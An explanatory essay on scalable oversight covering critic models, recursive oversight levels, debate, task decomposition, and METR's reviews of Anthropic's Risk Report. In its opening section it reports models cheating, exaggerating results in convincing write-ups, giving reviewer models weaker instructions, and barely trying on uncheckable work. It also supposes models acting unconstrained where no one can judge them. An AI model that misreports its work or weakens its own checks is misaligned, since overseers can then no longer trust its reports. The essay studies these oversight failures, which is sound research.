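A critic can see the relevant work and still accept a misleading account of it. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, often had one copy of Claude review another's work. On fairly simple tasks, the reviewer gave a reasonable picture if he told it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. On harder tasks, models sometimes wrote accounts that convinced reviewers that the work had achieved something it had not. Occasionally, these accounts convinced the reviewer even when he had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred.

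Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless they were told to look for it and what kind to expect. Even when a reviewer noticed that part of the task was missing, it often accepted the excuse if the model doing the task called the gap "future work" or a documented limitation. When models launched the reviewers themselves, they gave weaker instructions, which made the reviews less critical.

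A reviewer's verdict could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, which is the most worrying pattern for anyone who uses critics to choose between pieces of work. Greenblatt attributes this partly to runs that cheated and exaggerated, which achieved less but looked better. Picking the highest-scoring run could then mean picking a worse one.

Some of these problems with critics may be avoidable. A developer can give the reviewer only the code and data, without the write-up, choose the reviewer's instructions independently, and use a different company's model. The developer can also plant errors to measure what the reviewer misses. These steps should help a good deal, but a reviewer needs some explanation of a six-week research project, and the instructions can cover only the kinds of cheating that someone has thought of.

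Leike wanted to extend the scheme in levels. People can judge level-one tasks by themselves. For level two they need an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, for level three one trained on level two, and so on. He considers knowing which level a task is on a core difficulty. During training for level three, a model might recognise a level-four task, infer that nobody can judge it, and act without constraint.

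In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a similar chain, in which a weak AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. They measured how models of different ability performed in four games between an overseer and an opponent, and used the results to estimate how often the best achievable chain would succeed. The final AI was rated 400 Elo points above the first overseer, a gap that in chess would give the weaker player about one point in eleven. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10% in a game about finding a back door hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The games are much simpler than real oversight, and a real overseer may have advantages such as access to the other AI's internal workings. But the low figure for back doors suggests that adding levels does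 not help much if each one often fails.

### Debate and task decomposition

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for different answers, each trying to expose faults in the other's case. A person decides who wins, and training rewards the winner.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a company's accounts for the year, which cover 10,000 invoices, are correct. One AI claims that the yearly total is right. The other replies that the total for one part of the business is wrong, then narrows the error down to one department, one week and finally one invoice. If every total combines ten smaller ones, it takes four choices to get from the yearly total to a single invoice, so the judge has to check one invoice instead of 10,000.

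Supporters think debate could help with claims that something holds in every case, because a person who cannot check all the cases may still be able to judge the one that a well-informed opponent picks out. In complexity theory, a judge who without help can check only problems in NP could use debate to decide every problem in PSPACE, a class that experts believe is much larger. The theorem assumes that the debaters always find the best move and that the judge makes no mistakes about the last step.

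*Task decomposition* uses the same kind of tree but has no opponent. An AI or a person divides a task into pieces small enough to check, and someone checks the pieces and how they fit together. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise short passages of a novel, then summarise those summaries, until it had a summary of the whole book. People could rate each step without reading the book.

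Readers who knew the books gave only about 5% of the final summaries a 6 out of 7, roughly the level of a human-written summary. The model was a version of GPT-3, so its successors would do far better. The method also has a weakness that a better model would reduce but not remove. If a detail in chapter 2 looks minor, the model may leave it out, and whoever judges that step will probably agree. The people judging later steps never see the detail, so every step can pass its check even if the final summary lacks something essential to explaining the ending.

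Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had human judges answer questions about stories they could not see. Two models that could see the story argued for opposite answers, and could prove that their quotations from it were genuine. The judges got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% for people who had only the question. What the judges mainly lacked was access to the story, and the debaters gave them the relevant parts of it.

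The evidence that debate helps is weaker when the judge has the whole reference but lacks skill. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on several kinds of task, using judges weaker than the debaters. Debate always did better than having a single model argue for an answer that might be wrong. But when the judge could see everything it needed, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

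### Flaws that neither side can find

The problem with debate that theorists have studied most is the *obfuscated argument*, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020). A debater makes a long argument for a false conclusion. The opponent knows the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which.

Suppose one debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, meaning that it has no factors except 1 and itself. The opponent has run a fast test showing that the number has other factors, but the test does not reveal them. The first debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of those claims is false. The opponent has to pick one for the judge to examine, and will almost certainly pick one that is true.

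In this case the judge could run the same fast test, but most subjects don't have one. The opponent could object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. A judge who accepted this objection would have to reject long arguments in general, and many true conclusions need them.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. Another, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to identify which one is false. The prover then argues that one of the estimates is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. A dishonest prover that doesn't know where the flaw in its argument is has trouble finding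 an estimate it can show to be wrong. Under certain conditions, an honest debater can therefore win with roughly as much computing power as its opponent.

One of those conditions is stability, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps all being true, it has a 37% chance of being true when each step has a 99.9% chance, but only a 14% chance when each step has a 99.8% chance. Nobody could estimate the steps precisely enough for the method to work well on such an argument. The method suits conclusions supported by several separate lines of evidence, where one weak estimate matters less. Many legal and scientific arguments are like that, but computer security arguments often are not, because one flaw can be enough to make a system insecure.

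The new method does not remove the judge's errors either. If people consistently misjudge some kind of small claim, debaters can learn to steer the argument toward claims of that kind. Defenders reply that people are more reliable on a single invoice than on a year of accounts, and that developers can measure this reliability using claims they already know to be true or false. That seems right for invoices, but such claims are harder to find in subjects where experts still disagree.

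### Handing alignment research to AI

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers hope to train AI systems to do most of this research, because human researchers may not solve the problems in time. Leike applied his levels to alignment research too. If people can judge it at level two, they could accept a proposal when critics find no flaw in it that people can confirm.

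Leike himself raised the objection that an AI rewarded for convincing proposals may produce ones that look good but have a fundamental flaw. He admitted that it is hard to know whether people can judge a particular proposal. But he argued that it would be odd if good alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, because someone with a good idea could then convince only people who had already thought of it themselves.

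His reply shows that researchers can recognise some good ideas, but not that they can reject nearly all the bad ones, which is what matters when an AI can produce thousands of proposals. A field can make progress by eventually recognising good ideas, even if it also accepts bad ones for years.

Wentworth doubts that buyers of alignment research could tell good work from bad. Like the people who bought air conditioners, they would have a product that seems to work and wouldn't know what they had overlooked. One reply is that these buyers are experts. If today's alignment researchers could solve a problem themselves given another 20 years, they must be able to recognise progress on it, and AI only has to save them the time.

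That reply is weak because the researchers would spend many of the 20 years discovering that their earlier ideas were wrong. Mathematicians were able to judge Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, but they took eleven years to find its flaw. If researchers could succeed given more time, they could also judge the work given more time, but perhaps not within a month of receiving it. If AI did 20 years' worth of the team's research in one year, and checking it took the team a tenth as long as producing it themselves, they would need two years to check it.

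Osano (2026) argues in *Ascertaining Learning* that some AI work in university mathematics is easy to check, while other work takes nearly as much skill to check as to produce. He concludes that students should delegate only as much as they can verify independently. Researchers who followed the same rule would first hand over experiments with clear results, such as tests of whether a new method catches more planted errors, and would still decide for themselves what to measure.

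There is some evidence that models have more trouble with such questions. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June and found that it solved some software tasks no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. A reviewer who checked only its calculations would miss that kind of error, because a calculation can be correct even if it uses a poorly chosen measure. This evidence comes from one task, and there are stronger models now.

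Greenblatt had a similar impression of the earlier Opus models, which seemed barely to try on conceptual and written work that no program could check. He expects that once AI is capable enough, people will quickly have to hand it nearly all safety research, so it matters a great deal whether models do this kind of work well.

Supporters of using AI for alignment research can ask several models to attack each proposal, run experiments where possible, and begin with systems too weak to do serious harm. They also point out that checks on human alignment research are imperfect. These are good reasons to use AI for much of the work. Whether to rely on the results when releasing a more powerful system depends on how well people can check a claim that the system is safe.

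### METR's review of a safety claim

A review from October 2026 shows how hard that can be, even for specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. Three of its eight main claims are that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop many kinds of harm. The report rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such pervasive misalignment, so its argument depends heavily on the claims that the models don't have it and could not do much with it.

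METR assigned three people to assess the argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

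| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Was the risk low in July 2026? | Probably, as a best guess |
| What is the main reason to think so? | The models' limited capabilities, more than safeguards or alignment training |
| Does the report rule out misalignment? | No, it is "far from adequate" for doing so confidently |
| Would Anthropic's methods have detected a higher risk? | METR was not confident that they would |
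| Was monitoring as good as the public evidence suggested? | Probably not, judging by examples that Anthropic withheld from the public |

So METR could confirm that the conclusion was plausible, but not that the company's methods were good enough to establish it. The fourth answer concerns the safety assessment's miss rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that an assessment returns "low" in 95% of cases when the risk is low and 60% of cases when it is high. A "low" result then reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to 6.6%. If the assessment detected 95% of high-risk cases instead of 40%, the chance would fall to 0.6%.

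METR's main reason for agreeing may not apply to later models. A model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe may be safe whatever its goals are, but if its successor is strong enough to cause one, the conclusion would have to rest on the parts of the argument that METR found inadequate. The answer about monitoring matters because somebody who read only the public report would have judged the safeguards from a selection of the evidence, with no way to notice what was missing. A patient would have the same problem reading a summary of their own consultation that left out the warnings.

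A reviewer with more access can answer more questions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

METR had already challenged Anthropic's reasoning on another subject, the risks from AI that automates research. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR's reviewers did not think that Anthropic's February 2026 report adequately supported its conclusion. METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on the private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models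 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Even when METR gets more access, outsiders can't fully check its conclusions. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published its main conclusions freely and described what kinds of evidence were missing. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders have to trust METR's reading. This is still better than having to trust only the company that built the models.

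### If the check misses a third of errors

The same weakness in quick checks would affect the five schemes very differently. Suppose 20% of an AI's outputs are wrong and people miss a third of the errors. Perfect checks would catch every error. The table ranks the schemes from the smallest loss to the largest.

| Scheme | Accepted work that is wrong | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Critic models | 2.7% | The critic also misses a third, independently of the person |
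| Human approval | 7.7% | The person reads every output |
| Debate | 7.7% at first, up to 20% | Debaters learn which flaws the judge misses |
| Ratings for training | 41% after 20 rounds | Raters always miss the same third, and reject 10% of right answers |
| Alignment research | 55% of projects contain a wrong result | Each project depends on ten accepted results |

The figures depend on these assumptions, but the reasons for the order are more general. A critic gives each error a second chance to be caught. If the critic misses the same errors as the person, it adds nothing, and the figure in the first row rises to 7.7%. With human approval, a missed error does its damage once and does not make the next one more likely.

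Debate comes third because debaters can exploit a judge's weaknesses, although their opponents have a reason to expose them. Task decomposition without an opponent can do much worse. If an answer needs ten pieces, each with the error rate above, it does as badly as the research projects in the last row.

Ratings rank lower because training makes the errors that raters miss more common. The figure assumes that raters miss the same kinds of errors every time. If they instead missed a random third of errors each time, 20 rounds of the same training would remove almost all errors.

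Alignment research comes last because its later results build on earlier ones, whereas an error in one invoice doesn't affect the next. Suppose researchers accept a flawed method for detecting deception and use it to decide which AI systems to trust with further research. Those systems might then produce and approve the next detection method, and the people relying on it would have no sign that anything had gone wrong.
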